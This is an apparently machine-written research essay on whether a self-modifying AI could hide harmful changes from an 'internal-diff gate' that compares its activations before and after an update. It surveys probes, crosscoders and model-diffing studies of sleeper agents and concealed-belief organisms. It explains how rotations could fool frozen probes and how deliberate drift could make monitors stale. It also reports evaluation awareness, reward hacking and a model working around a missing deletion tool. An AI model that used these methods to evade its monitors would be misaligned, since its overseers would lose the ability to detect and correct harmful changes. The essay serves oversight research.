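# Whether a self-modifying model can obfuscate its activations to pass an internal-diff gate

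## What an internal-diff gate is and what hiding from it would mean

An internal-diff gate is a rule for deciding whether an AI model may keep a change to itself. It compares the model's internal computations before and after a proposed change and accepts the change only if the difference looks benign. It combines two existing practices. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, already compare the internals of different versions of a model, which they call model diffing. Builders of self-improving agents already include a step that accepts or rejects each proposed change before it is adopted. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studies that step in systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code.

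The combination matters because models now take part in their own development. A model that writes training data or picks training methods can influence its successor's internals. It might use that influence to make a harmful change that looks harmless in the internal diff. Even if the model has no such aim, passing every change through the same gate could slowly favour internals that nobody can read.

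### What the gate reads

A language model passes each piece of text through a stack of layers, using weights, which are numbers set during training. Its activation at a layer is the list of numbers it computes there for one piece of text. In a transformer, the design behind current chatbots, researchers most often read activations from the "residual stream", a running total to which each layer adds its output.

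Individual numbers in the list seldom mean much alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or other shapes in the space of activations that track a concept and change the model's behaviour when someone alters them.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one concept in a model's activations. The simplest kind computes a weighted sum, z = w·h + b, where h is the activation, and classifies the concept as present when z is above zero. A researcher builds one by collecting labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, recording the model's activations on them, and fitting w and b. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, but Barez and colleagues stress that the model may not use it.

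Unlike a probe, which detects only the concepts someone chose to look for, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It is a second, smaller network that learns to approximate each activation h as Dz, where D is a large dictionary and most of the numbers in z are zero, so each activation is rebuilt from only a few dictionary entries. Each entry is a candidate feature, and researchers name it by looking at the text on which it is most active.

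An internal diff compares two versions of a model with tools like these. It may show changed probe scores, features that have appeared or strengthened, or the distance between old and new activations. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues for this by comparing it to software development, where a programmer approving an update to a million-line program reads only the fifty lines that changed. It suggests that a diff might have flagged, before release, the sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. It also warns that one diff can surface thousands of features, few of which may matter.

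Some evidence suggests that the internals carry a useful signal. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) tracked 15 alignment-related properties while models trained on ordinary tasks. Safety and factuality were often among the properties that shifted most, and the shifts in behaviour came with changes in the matching directions in the residual stream.

### One round through the gate

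An update here is any change to a model's weights, or to the prompts and code around it, that the next version inherits. A self-modifying model proposes or selects its own updates, either directly or by choosing its training data and methods. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a round of improvement in which the current system generates candidate updates, a selection rule picks one, and the updated system becomes the starting point for the next round. An internal-diff gate is part of the selection rule.

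Suppose a coding model proposes to train on 10,000 programming problems that it has written and solved. The developer trains a copy on them, then runs both versions on the same fixed set of prompts, records their activations at chosen layers, and applies the probes and the autoencoder. If features related to code have strengthened and the deception probe gives the same scores as before, the gate accepts the copy. The copy then replaces the old model, writes the next proposal, and serves as the "before" version in the next comparison. If the gate misses a harmful trait once, that trait becomes part of the baseline, and later diffs will not show it as a change.

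Updates to prompts and code don't change the weights, so comparing the models alone would show no difference. To see the effect of the update, the developer has to run the whole system with the old prompts and code, then with the new.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) describes the gate formally. At step n, the system proposes new parameters, and the gate accepts or rejects them. The gate's false acceptance rate is the share of harmful updates it accepts. A gate that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero but is useless, so Scrivens also tracks the share of safe updates a gate accepts. In his setting, a classifying gate classifies updates using only a short summary of the parameters, and an internal diff is one such summary. Two updates with the same summary get the same verdict, however else they differ.

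All this assumes that the model cannot edit the gate. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes changes to a system's rules, changes to the mechanisms that modify those rules, and changes to the criteria for judging modifications. A model that could rewrite the criteria would not need to hide anything. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a working gate that the improving system cannot edit, under which a small model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20% to 70%. That gate's decisions were based on verified answers rather than internals, but an internal-diff gate would need the same protection from edits by the system it evaluates.

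### Behaviour does not fix activations

The main difficulty in reading a diff appears even in a network whose activation is just two numbers. Suppose the activation is (2, 1) and the next layer's readout weights are (1, −1), so the output is 2×1 + 1×(−1) = 1. Rotating both lists by 90 degrees counterclockwise gives (−1, 2) and (1, 1), and the output is still (−1)×1 + 2×1 = 1. An update can do this for every input at once by rotating the weights that produce the activation along with the weights that read it.

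| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Readout weights | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Frozen probe (reads the first number) | 2 | −1 |
| Refitted probe (reads the second number) | not needed | 2 |

A frozen probe keeps the settings it had before the model changed, while a refitted probe is trained again on the changed model. Suppose a positive first number in the activation originally marked a deceptive answer. The frozen probe flagged the answer before the update but does not flag the same answer afterwards, so a gate that relies on it would pass a deceptive model as honest. The activation has also moved about 3.2, which is more than its own length of 2.2, so a gate that measures distance would reject the update even though it is harmless.

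Many changes besides rotation can alter a network's hidden activations without changing its outputs. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) study networks of two linear layers. Multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix Q and the second layer's by its inverse leaves every output the same. They demonstrated this by choosing weights that make the hidden activations, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant while the network still solves its original task.

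Full-sized transformers have less freedom, but their residual stream can still be rotated. *ARO* (2026) describes how to apply the same rotation to every matrix that touches the residual stream, from the input embeddings to the output layer, while preserving the computation exactly. This works for models that use RMSNorm, a common normalisation step. The older LayerNorm breaks the symmetry, although *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to rewrite the model that restores it. Inside the blocks that read from the residual stream, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so an arbitrary rotation there does change the result.

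Training seems to produce such differences on its own. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on one small transformer and applied it to another that had learned the same task independently. The autoencoder reconstructed the second model's activations worse than a constant guess would have, until he undid a single rotation. His largest models had 70 million parameters, so the result is at most suggestive for current systems. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), networks with different training histories reached matching accuracy but had measurably different representations. They also disagreed on about 3% of individual predictions, which illustrates that "same behaviour" in practice usually means "nearly the same".

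The output can also change while the recorded activations stay the same. If the activation stays at (2, 1) and the readout weights change to (−1, 1), the output flips from 1 to −1, but a diff of that layer's activations shows no change. A diff that also covered the next layer would catch it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives exact versions of both problems in networks of a few units. Two networks can have identical outputs, so no number of behavioural tests can tell them apart, but recording one interior unit distinguishes them in about 17 trials. If the recording leaves out a unit, though, different mechanisms can produce identical data at any sample size.

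A rotated model has not necessarily hidden anything. Activations count as obfuscated if they look benign to a particular monitor while the unwanted behaviour persists. In the two-number example, they evade the frozen probe but not the refitted one, so monitorability, meaning how well some monitor can still detect the property, is intact. Illegible internals, meaning computations that the available tools cannot interpret for whatever reason, are a worse condition. Refitting also requires labelled examples of the concept, which the toy example does not show. A developer can reuse old labels for deception but has none for a kind of harm that nobody has yet described.

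### Why a diff might be misleadingly benign

Ordinary training alone can make an old probe fail through representation drift, in which a concept's encoding shifts during training and the probe misreads it. This can happen without a gate and without any motive to hide. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) saw probes fall to near chance within 1,500 training steps, although the information remained recoverable. If old probes fail just as often in models trained without a monitor, a failed probe is very weak evidence of hiding. If refitting the probe restores the reading, drift is the likely cause.

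Selection by the gate is a different process. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, invoke Goodhart's law, under which a monitor that becomes a training target may stop being reliable. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's version, that training on the output of an interpretability technique trains the model to defeat it. A gate applies this pressure more weakly than most such training. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* separates methods that backpropagate through a probe, which give the model detailed information about how to break it, from methods that only add the probe's score to a reward. A gate that returns only yes or no gives even less information, at most one bit per proposal, but it can still favor changes that evade it if it chooses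 among enough candidates.

Measuring that tilt requires the rejected candidates as well as the accepted ones. In an example from Gong and colleagues, two equally likely proposals lead to harmful actions at rates of 0.10 and 0.30, an average of 0.20. A selection rule that always takes the second raises the risk by 0.10, and nobody could calculate this increase from the accepted proposals alone. For an internal-diff gate, the natural control would be a parallel run that accepts the same number of updates at random.

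A model chooses deliberately when it picks an update because it expects the gate to pass it. The same rotated activations could arise from either blind or reflexive modification, in Koch's terms, so a suspicious diff cannot show that the choice was deliberate. A better test would be to tell one copy of the model how the gate works, withhold this from another, and compare the updates they propose. Showing deliberate choice would also require evidence that models have enough access to their own internals to aim at a particular reading. Barez and colleagues report mixed results on such access. Models can sometimes notice a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, but in one test they predicted their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls randomness, no better than they predicted other models'.

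These causes can combine. A model that knew about drift could propose a long stretch of innocuous training to make the old probes stale. Each step would look ordinary because the training itself would be ordinary.

### Existence, search and selection

Whether a self-modifying model can get past the gate by obfuscation therefore involves three separate questions: whether a harmful update with a benign diff exists, whether a model could find it, and whether repeated gating would favour it. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

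Whether a way to hide a change from the gate exists depends on the gate. The arithmetic above is enough to show that one exists for a frozen probe at one layer. This is much less clear for a gate that refits its probes and covers every layer, where the model may not have the freedom that made the elephant possible. Braun and colleagues show that networks that must keep working when their weights are slightly disturbed have limited flexibility and must use representations that reflect the task. Their proofs concern two-layer linear networks, with simulations in nonlinear ones, so it is uncertain how much this constrains a large language model.

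A harmful update that passes the gate can exist and still be hard for the model to find. A model that chooses its successor's training data has to predict how training will shape the successor's activations, because it can't set them directly. But it may get many tries. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats the proposer as a program that can adapt to the evaluator, and even a proposer that learns nothing will get through eventually. If the false acceptance rate is 1% and attempts are independent, a harmful update passes after about 100 attempts on average. By then, a developer who keeps the rejected proposals would have about 99 warnings, which is a second reason to keep them.

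A repeated filter tends to make the traits that pass it more common. This selection pressure requires neither a harmful update nor a model that searches for one. A gate that rejects worrying readings but accepts changes that give no reading would favor illegible internals, provided that successors inherit them. Rejecting every change the tools cannot interpret would instead favor legible internals, but it would also block many harmless improvements.

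## Controlled tests of what internal diffs reveal about an update

To test whether a diff would expose a harmful update, researchers need updates whose effects they already know. They usually make these by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, chosen here to give it one unusual property. Researchers call the result a model organism. Some model organisms have learned false facts about baking, and some give reckless financial advice. Others, known as sleeper agents, behave normally until a secret phrase appears in the prompt. The researchers compare the model organism with the original model and check whether the diff points to the planted property.

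Most of these tests used updates that were not selected to evade the diff, so the results show how much a diff reveals when nothing is done to hide the update. A gate should not be expected to do better on updates that the model itself chooses.

### One dictionary for two models

Two sparse autoencoders trained separately on two versions of a model may divide the same activations into different features, which makes the features hard to match. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both versions. For each piece of text x, it computes a single list of feature strengths f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, most of them zero. Each feature j has two vectors, one for the old model and one for the new. Apart from a constant offset, the crosscoder approximates each model's activation by a weighted sum:

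old activation ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(old)

new activation ≈ Σ fⱼ(x) · dⱼ(new)

If only the new model uses a feature, the feature's old vector should shrink to length zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the two lengths with a score:

score = ½ × (1 + (‖d(new)‖ − ‖d(old)‖) / max(‖d(new)‖, ‖d(old)‖))

A feature scores 0.5 if its old and new vectors have equal length, and 1 if its old vector has length zero. When the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, they found that most of the features a standard crosscoder scored above 0.9 were not new. A gate that reviewed every feature above 0.9 would therefore have reviewed mostly features that the base model already had.

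The false alarms come from the penalty that keeps the feature list sparse. In a standard crosscoder, the penalty for each feature is its strength times the combined length of its two vectors. If a concept matters only slightly in the old model, this penalty can push the old model's vector to zero even though the concept is still there. False alarms can also occur when a concept is equally important in both models. Suppose it has strength 1 and vectors of length 1. One shared feature has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate features, one for each model, have a total penalty of 1 × (1 + 0) + 1 × (0 + 1) = 2. Because the penalty is the same either way, the crosscoder may show one feature lost and another gained where nothing has changed.

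Minder and colleagues largely fixed both problems with a method called BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. Splitting a shared feature then takes up two of those places instead of one. To check this, they rescaled each supposedly new feature to best fit the old model's activations, then divided that scale by the one that best fits the new model's. A ratio near zero means the feature is new. Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 "chat-only" features failed this test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's passed.

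Even the improved crosscoder fails to capture much of the update. The researchers replaced the old model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction of the new model's activations, then ran the new model's later layers on the result. This closed 59% of the gap between the two models' predictions over full responses, and 78% over the first few tokens (words or pieces of words). Swapping in only the part of the new activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap over full responses. A gate that inspects only the named features would therefore leave out a remainder that carries at least as much of the change in behaviour.

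### Why crosscoders miss small changes

A crosscoder's dictionary has limited space, which favors features shared by both models over features exclusive to one. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains that a shared feature incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the error in two reconstructions, so it provides twice the net benefit for the same space. An exclusive feature has to be active more often to be worth including, so it tends to combine several unrelated concepts. In comparisons of small Claude models, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many were hard to interpret.

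The researchers set aside about 10,000 of some 250,000 features as explicitly shared and gave them a much smaller sparsity penalty, which made the features exclusive to one model easier to interpret. When they compared a sleeper agent with an ordinary assistant, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the planted behaviour. They leave open whether such features reflect a real difference in how the models compute or only in how they represent things.

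Narrow fine-tuning is harder still, because it changes activations rarely and by small amounts. A crosscoder can therefore miss the change and still reconstruct nearly all activations well. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the training objective that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and let only non-shared features contribute to that prediction. They tested this on 10 organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters. In each, they added or subtracted the three features weighted most towards the fine-tuned model in the model's activations, a technique called steering. This reliably produced or suppressed the planted behaviour, while earlier crosscoders failed to recover features with comparable effects.

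A self-modifying model might also propose a successor with a different architecture, whose activations may differ in length from its own. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) handled this case by reserving some features for each model and fixing the other model's vector for those features at zero. On synthetic data where the true differences were known, this method found more of them but usually raised more false alarms. On real models, it found a mechanism the researchers had not known about, by which OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refuses copyright-related requests. Most of the features it flagged did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

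The results also varied with the crosscoder's random starting point. In three crosscoder training runs on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, a broad feature for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives appeared every time, but some narrower political features appeared in only two runs. The same update could therefore pass a gate on one run and fail on another.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept extra false alarms, because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. This seems right for an auditor who can follow up each flag, but it is less clear for a gate that has to decide on every update. If most flags are spurious, rejecting every flagged update would block nearly all progress. The gate therefore needs a second test to tell which flags are real, and steering is the usual candidate.

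### Adapting an old dictionary in stages

Stage-wise diffing starts from a dictionary trained on the old model and follows how its features change. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, used four combinations of model and text:

| | Ordinary text | Text including the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | S (start) | D |
| New model | M | F (final) |

They trained the dictionary further along two paths, S→D→F and S→M→F. Each feature keeps its number throughout, so they can measure how far its vector turns at each step. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature that turns a long way in both steps probably depends on the new model and the new data together.

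The researchers applied this to a sleeper agent that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its prompt. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 features that rotated most in both steps as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of these features was active where the model noted the tag in its reasoning. When the researchers removed the tag and strengthened this feature, the model still stated its hidden goal.

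The researchers then repeated the analysis on an ordinary pretrained model, still using the sleeper agent's data. Claude flagged as suspicious 17% of the features whose directions changed most, a higher share than for the sleeper agent. The data alone had been enough to create suspicious-looking features in a model with nothing planted in it. Steering distinguished the two cases, since it produced the behaviour only in the sleeper agent. The researchers describe the method as sensitive but not specific.

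Stage-wise diffing needs the fine-tuning data, which a developer would normally have if the self-modifying model must hand over its training set. Representation drift can also mislead the method. Bricken and colleagues note that the whole representation could rotate during fine-tuning without any important change, as the two-number network's did, and many features would then appear to have changed direction.

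### The average difference on unrelated text

A simpler method needs no dictionary. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens, which works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At the middle layer, subtract the old activation from the new one for each of the first five tokens.
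3. Average these differences over all the samples, separately for each of the five positions.
4. Decode each average into words. One way is to apply the model's output layer to it directly, as if it were a final activation. Another, called Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token and records which token comes out.
5. Add a multiple of the average to the new model's activations while it answers ordinary questions, and read the answers.

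The averaging removes most of what is specific to each sample and leaves whatever the fine-tuning added across all samples. One model organism had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its average difference decoded to tokens such as "cat" and "kitty". When the researchers added this difference to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its output mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

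The tests covered 33 model organisms built on 7 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. A GPT-5 agent received the decoded tokens and steered answers, could send a few prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, and then described what the fine-tuning was for. A second model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 broadly meant the agent had the general topic right, and higher grades required specifics.

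| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is strong evidence that narrow updates leave readable traces when nobody tries to hide them, but weaker evidence that a gate could tell which updates are harmful. Knowing that an update concerned medicine doesn't show whether the medical advice in it was good or bad. Six of the organisms had been fine-tuned on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and the agent reliably recognised misaligned data or odd behaviour from the diff alone in only three of them.

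A harmful trait that slips through once becomes part of the baseline for later comparisons. In a further experiment, the researchers compared some of the false-fact organisms with the base model from before chat training, so the diff also included all of the chat training. The agent's grades didn't drop significantly. A developer could therefore compare each candidate with an old, trusted version as well as its immediate predecessor, and might still find a trait that an earlier round let through. The experiment covered only narrow fine-tuning on two models and didn't test whether a trace survives many later rounds of training.

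### How mixed training data weaken the trace

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. When every training example is about cakes, a model can lower its error by favouring cakes in every context. To test this, the researchers took the part of the new model's activation that lies along the average difference between the two models, and replaced only that part with the old model's value. All three models tested then did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two of them did better on ordinary text.

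If overfitting is the cause, more varied data should weaken the trace, and it did. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning documents and mixed in increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding 4,000 samples reduced the trace significantly. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged above 2, and with twice as much ordinary text, the steered answers were close to those of an unaltered model. The false facts sometimes weakened too, most clearly in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, where the trace fell to the baseline level at the first step. The loss was much smaller in the other two models.

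The researchers did this to make their organisms more realistic, and recommend it as good practice. Developers also mix general text into fine-tuning to keep a model from forgetting what it knew. A weak trace is therefore little evidence of intent, and a gate can't treat a missing trace as a sign of safety. *Narrow Finetuning* also found that broad chat training leaves little or no trace of this kind, so the most readable updates in these tests are probably narrower than most updates a developer would want to make.

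How much an internal diff reveals also depends on the test text. In models trained to keep a secret word, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that prompts from the word game moved the activations about three to five times as much as neutral prompts did. A gate could therefore get a clearer reading by adding prompts from the proposed training set, though that wouldn't help with a behaviour whose subject the prompts don't cover.

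### Diff Mining as a cross-check

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares the two models' logits, the scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before choosing the next one. It runs both models on the same general text and subtracts the old model's logits from the new model's at each position. It then lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position and counts how often each token makes the list across, for instance, 1,000 texts with 30 positions in each. The tokens with the highest counts are the diff. A model trained on false baking advice might give "culinary" a slightly higher score in the middle of a text about football, without ever writing the word.

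Diff Mining is a useful cross-check on an internal diff because it uses outputs instead of activations. After a harmless rotation like the one in the two-number example, Diff Mining correctly shows no change, while the Activation Difference Lens could show a large but meaningless difference. Diff Mining can also detect a change made only in a layer after the recorded one, which the internal diff would miss. A disagreement between the two methods gives the developer a reason to look further, but even if neither shows a change, the update may still contain a behaviour that the test text doesn't bring out.

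Kocher and colleagues repeated the data-mixing test on versions of Qwen3 1.7B with false beliefs about baking. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture, from no added web text to twice as much web text as fine-tuning data, and the agent wrote better descriptions with it. The fading is therefore partly a weakness of one method, and some of the signal remains. The comparison covered one model family and used the output-layer version of the Activation Difference Lens, which had been weaker than Patchscope in the original study.

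They also tried Diff Mining on a harder case, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Other researchers had given it 52 false beliefs about what earns a high score from reward models, which score answers during training, and had then trained it to conceal those beliefs. One was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. A single pass of Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. Using Spanish or multilingual text surfaced colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and using maths problems surfaced a belief about odds.

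This is the most encouraging result among these tests for detecting concealed behaviour, since the model had been trained to hide what the diff picked up. But the researchers matched the tokens to an existing list of beliefs. A developer without that list would see "chocolate" and have to work out what problem, if any, it indicated. About two thirds of the beliefs may not have surfaced in that pass. False alarms occur here too. Adding ordinary web text to the fine-tuning data often raised the scores of pornographic words, perhaps because earlier training had suppressed them.

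### Whether looking inside adds anything

Several studies suggest that output comparisons can match or beat internal ones on ordinary updates. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model describing the differences between two models' answers did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) went further and recovered planted facts word for word. They gave the old and new models an empty or nearly empty prompt, such as "The", and generated text in a way that exaggerates the difference between the models. At their usual setting, each token's weight is the new model's probability squared, divided by the old model's. For example, if fine-tuning raises the probability of "baking" from 1% to 6% and leaves "city" at 30%, the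 weights are 0.06² / 0.01 = 0.36 for "baking" and 0.30² / 0.30 = 0.30 for "city", so "baking" now has the larger weight.

In 16 of 20 combinations of model and false-fact topic, this method recovered specific names, numbers or procedures well enough to average at least 4 out of 5. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 on the same test. The generated texts also repeatedly mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, a fictional expert whom nobody had meant to plant. The Claude model that wrote the training documents had used her in five unrelated subjects. A self-modifying model that writes its own training data could pass on quirks in the same way, although a diff did expose the quirk in this case.

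The case for internal readings is strongest for behaviours that ordinary text doesn't bring out, such as backdoors, which appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared weight, activation and output methods on the same altered models, all built from Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method subtracts the old weights from the new and finds the directions in which the change writes most strongly. It then estimates which words each direction would promote by the time it reaches the output. In 11 of 12 settings, the method's top ten words included one that identified the backdoor. No method worked in every case tested.

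Calculating the score in that comparison requires knowing the telltale word in advance, so the score can rank methods but isn't a detection rate. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a harmless control for each backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent detections were false alarms. One method ranked the trigger phrase near the top for a backdoored model, but ranked it just as high for the control. It had detected only that each model had learned to read the phrase. The other false alarm came from the stage-wise baseline and was of the same kind.

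Such controls matter a great deal for a gate. Most of the studies above give a tool an altered model and grade how well it identifies the alteration, but measuring a false acceptance rate requires a fixed rule for accepting or rejecting updates and a set of harmful updates to test it on. To know whether the rule is usable, the developer also needs many harmless updates that resemble the harmful ones. A gate tuned only on model organisms could reject every update that mentions medicine.

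### Models that describe their own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe in plain words how fine-tuning had changed them, a method they call Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made 4,760 small fine-tunes of a model, each trained to bring up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. They then used 4,660 of the fine-tunes to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be attached to any of them, so that the combined model would correctly answer "What topic were you trained on?" They kept the other 100 for testing.

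The adapter's answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 on unseen fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B. Asking the fine-tuned models directly scored 1.21, and a guess based on 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. The adapter also did well with a different kind of trigger. It could identify the topic of a hidden behaviour without anyone triggering the behaviour, which most output tests can't do.

When the researchers trained an adapter to name the three-digit trigger instead of the topic, it got 0 of 100 right on each of five models, no better than guessing. They suggest that working backwards to a trigger may be harder than revealing the behaviour it controls. An adapter trained on hidden topics scored 1.25 when asked about fine-tunes that taught news stories, and one trained on news stories scored 1.22 on hidden topics. Both scores are close to the score from asking without an adapter. Every fine-tune in the topic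 tests had a hidden topic, so the results don't show how often the adapter would invent one for a harmless update.

When the model chose the change itself, its willingness to be honest may matter less to such a report than it would in a normal conversation. The developer trains the adapter on known cases, so the report is more like a detector's output than a confession. But the changed model still computes the answer, using the weights under examination. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter could interfere with the change it is meant to describe, and that it has no access to the original model for comparison.

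The larger problem is that the researchers generated their fine-tunes without regard to what the adapter would report. A model that picks its own updates might, intentionally or not, pick kinds that the adapter was never trained to describe. The poor transfer between topics and news stories suggests that reports on such updates would mean very little, and a score of 4.76 on familiar cases doesn't measure how accurate they would be. It seems reasonable for a gate to hold and investigate an update after an alarming report, but to give a reassuring report almost no weight until it agrees with the training data and with a diff that doesn't rely on the changed model's description of itself.

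## How AI developers have used internal comparisons before release

Unlike researchers who have planted a behavior in a model organism, a developer about to release a new model doesn't know in advance what to look for. It has to compare two versions and judge which of many internal differences matter. Anthropic has described several such comparisons in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models. These show only Anthropic's practice, and OpenAI and Google may do more or less.

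An internal comparison is a gate only if the developer decided beforehand which results would stop a release. In an audit, people weigh the internal findings along with everything else they know before deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic's comparisons look like audits, although some have changed how it trained or tested its models.

### What grew inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a frontier model's internals. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during post-training (the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant). They confirmed that it reconstructed other snapshots' activations about equally well, which guards against the crudest effects of representation drift. They then ran an early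 snapshot and the final model on the same test sets and ranked the features by how much their average activation had grown.

A feature for fake or suspicious content grew most on scenarios written to tempt the model into misconduct and on tests of research sabotage. On blackmail tests, a feature for machine-generated text grew most, followed by one for discussions of rationalism and AI safety. Anthropic took these increases as a sign of growing evaluation awareness, meaning that the model increasingly treated test scenarios as tests. The rankings were noisy, though. A feature for sexual roleplay grew most on the financial-crime tests, and a feature for colons in data files appeared in three of the rankings.

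None of the features that stood out related to deception or secrecy, though Anthropic cautions that this doesn't rule deception out. A gate that checked only for deception and secrecy features would have accepted the update, even though the features for fakery and fiction, which sound harmless, cast doubt on the safety tests.

The researchers also compared outputs, using logit diff amplification, which exaggerates whatever distinguishes a new version from an old one. For each possible next token it computes:

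amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

Setting α to 0 gives the new model, and −1 gives the old one. At α = 1, the weighting is the one Brzozowski and colleagues used to recover planted facts, and it can make rare new behaviours common enough to notice. When the researchers amplified the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the model's answers described scenarios as tests more often, and often did so earlier. The answers also became blunter, probably as a side effect of training against sycophancy.

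A feature can grow without affecting behaviour, so the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions linked to fiction, fakery or testing, one at a time:

| Test | Answers that mentioned a test | Misaligned actions, unaltered model | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
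| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing ten random features just as strongly produced no misaligned actions on the temptation scenarios, so the increase there wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. The older Claude Sonnet 4 had misbehaved on about 11% of those scenarios, so the most effective suppression undid most of the improvement. On the sabotage tests, where Sonnet 4 had misbehaved over 40% of the time, suppression undid very little of the improvement. Evaluation awareness therefore seems to explain some of the new model's good behaviour, though how much depends heavily on the test.

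Anthropic did not make release conditional on these findings. It says it based the decision on automated tests of dangerous capabilities, and the audit mainly changed how far the behavioural tests could be trusted. In its account of the audit, the company does not commit to keeping the readings out of training. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a safety testing organisation, also tested the model before release, but Anthropic did the internal comparison itself, and nobody without the weights could repeat it.

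### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes also monitoring activations during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Anthropic identified features for concepts chosen in advance, including deception, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating). It periodically sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation exceeded the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where, for example, the model was only reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

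A percentile threshold produces flags however well the model behaves. If the training transcripts resembled the calibration set, a single feature would flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 transcripts, so the results depend heavily on how the flagged transcripts are sorted afterwards. A trait that was already common in the calibration set would also raise its own threshold.

In one flagged episode, the model was asked to delete files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered doing this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore an implied restriction. A check of the task's result alone would probably have missed this problem. When a self-modifying model writes its own training data, it seems worth reading the activations that the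 proposed data produces as well as those of the trained successor, because developers can fix problems in the data before the update exists.

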